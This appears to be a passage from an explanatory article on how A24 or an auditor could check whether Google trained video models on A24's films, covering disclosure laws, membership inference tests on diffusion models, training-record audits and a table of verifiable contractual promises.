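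The wording "sources or owners" goes further than the European template, and a developer that described its data very precisely might name A24. But the law requires only a summary of datasets, so a dataset called "licensed film and television" could contain any studio's work. The law also applies only to systems available to the public, so it would not cover a private storyboard tool for A24's directors. It contains no penalties of its own, which probably leaves enforcement to the state's general consumer law.

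Neither law would reveal whether Google had trained on a particular film. They are more useful for catching a large contradiction, such as if Google said that it used no licensed video and A24 later announced a training license.

### Can anyone tell from the model itself?

Researchers have tried to work out what a model learned from by testing the model, a method called membership inference. A model usually does slightly better on examples it trained on. An image generator learns by estimating noise, so the tester gives it many noisy versions of picture $x$ and averages its error:

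$$L(x) = \text{average of } \lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon} \rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise the tester added and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the model's estimate. If $L(x)$ is below some threshold, the tester guesses that the picture was in the training data.

The test's true-positive rate is the share of training pictures it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other pictures it wrongly flags. A test meant to support an accusation needs a very low false-positive rate.

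Membership inference can work fairly well on small models. In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023), Duan and colleagues used a model trained on tens of thousands of tiny images and identified about 38% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2024), Dubiński and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and identified only a few percent at the same false-positive rate, barely better than guessing.

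Large models are harder to test because each picture is a tiny part of the training data, and the model may have trained on it only once or twice. The model's error on a training picture therefore differs very little from its error on a similar new one. The error often varies much more with the picture's content, since a plain gray wall produces a low error whether or not it was in the training data.

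A film contains many frames, however, and weak evidence from each frame can add up. Suppose a test catches 3% of training frames, wrongly flags 1% of others, and someone runs it on 1,000 frames from different scenes. If Google trained on the film, the test should flag about 30 frames. If not, it should flag about 10, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1.$$

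Thirty flags would be more than six standard deviations above the number expected by chance. The real evidence would be weaker, because frames from one film resemble each other and the test's errors tend to occur together. Still, *CDI* (Dubiński et al., 2025) showed that combining several such signals can reveal with over 99% confidence whether a model trained on someone's collection, in some cases from only 70 pictures.

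A24 would have trouble using these tests because they usually need the model's errors or other internal measurements, and Google's customers see only the finished images and videos. A positive result also wouldn't show whether Google got the film from A24 or from YouTube.

A24 could get around the second problem with unused, unpublished takes. It would randomly divide them into two groups, let the storyboard or editing tool process one, and keep the other on its own computers. If a later Google model did clearly better on the first group, the most likely explanation would be that Google had trained on those takes. A24 would still need Google's help to measure the model's errors, so a contract should provide for the test.

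### Opening the training records

An auditor with access to Google's training records could answer the question much more directly by searching them for A24's films and production material. A good record lists every file in a training run, its source, the permission that covered it, and the models trained on it. The auditor could also check whether Google had used preference data from A24's filmmakers, which membership inference would struggle to detect.

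Cropping or compressing a video changes the file, so the auditor couldn't rely on finding exact copies and would need software that recognizes matching pictures, as YouTube's Content ID does. The studios' lawyers won similar access in their lawsuit against Midjourney, but it took more than a year. A24 could have written that access into a contract from the start.

Such an audit can still fail if the records are incomplete. An engineer might copy a folder of storyboard feedback into an experiment without logging it. Researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove which data a model was trained on, by saving the model at intervals during training and letting an auditor rerun parts of the process. Nobody appears to have used such a method on a model as large as the ones Google sells. For now, an auditor would have to compare the logs with storage records and interview the engineers.

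### What a checkable assurance would say

"No access to the library" leaves out most of what an auditor would need to know. A checkable promise would cover at least these points.

| Point | What the promise should state | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Finished films, scripts, raw footage, storyboard frames, filmmakers' choices and written feedback, including material from films not yet finished | Compare A24's record of what it shared with Google's record of what it received |
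| Uses barred | Pretraining, fine-tuning, training on preferences and choosing between models, with any exceptions listed | Search the training and testing records |
| Other copies | Whether the ban also covers copies from YouTube or the open web | Search the training data for matching pictures |
| Retention and deletion | How long Google keeps each type of material, and what happens to a model trained on it by mistake | Inspect storage records and certificates of deletion |
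| Affiliates and later models | Whether the ban binds Google's other divisions and contractors, and every future model | Trace where the files and any adapted models went |
| Audit | Who may inspect the records, how often, and whether the public sees the result | Publish the auditor's conclusion |
| Duration | Whether the limits outlast the partnership, and who must hear about a change | Publish any amendment that weakens the promise |

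Google probably couldn't accept a ban on all of these uses, since it joined the partnership partly to get filmmakers' feedback. It could accept a ban with clear exceptions. For example, Google might keep a director's complaint that Tom always stands by the door and use it to redesign the tool, but promise to delete the 120 frames within 30 days and never train on them.

The companies could publish a promise like this without releasing the rest of their contract. A named executive at each company should sign it, so that directors could cite it in their own contracts and a regulator could clearly attribute it to the companies.
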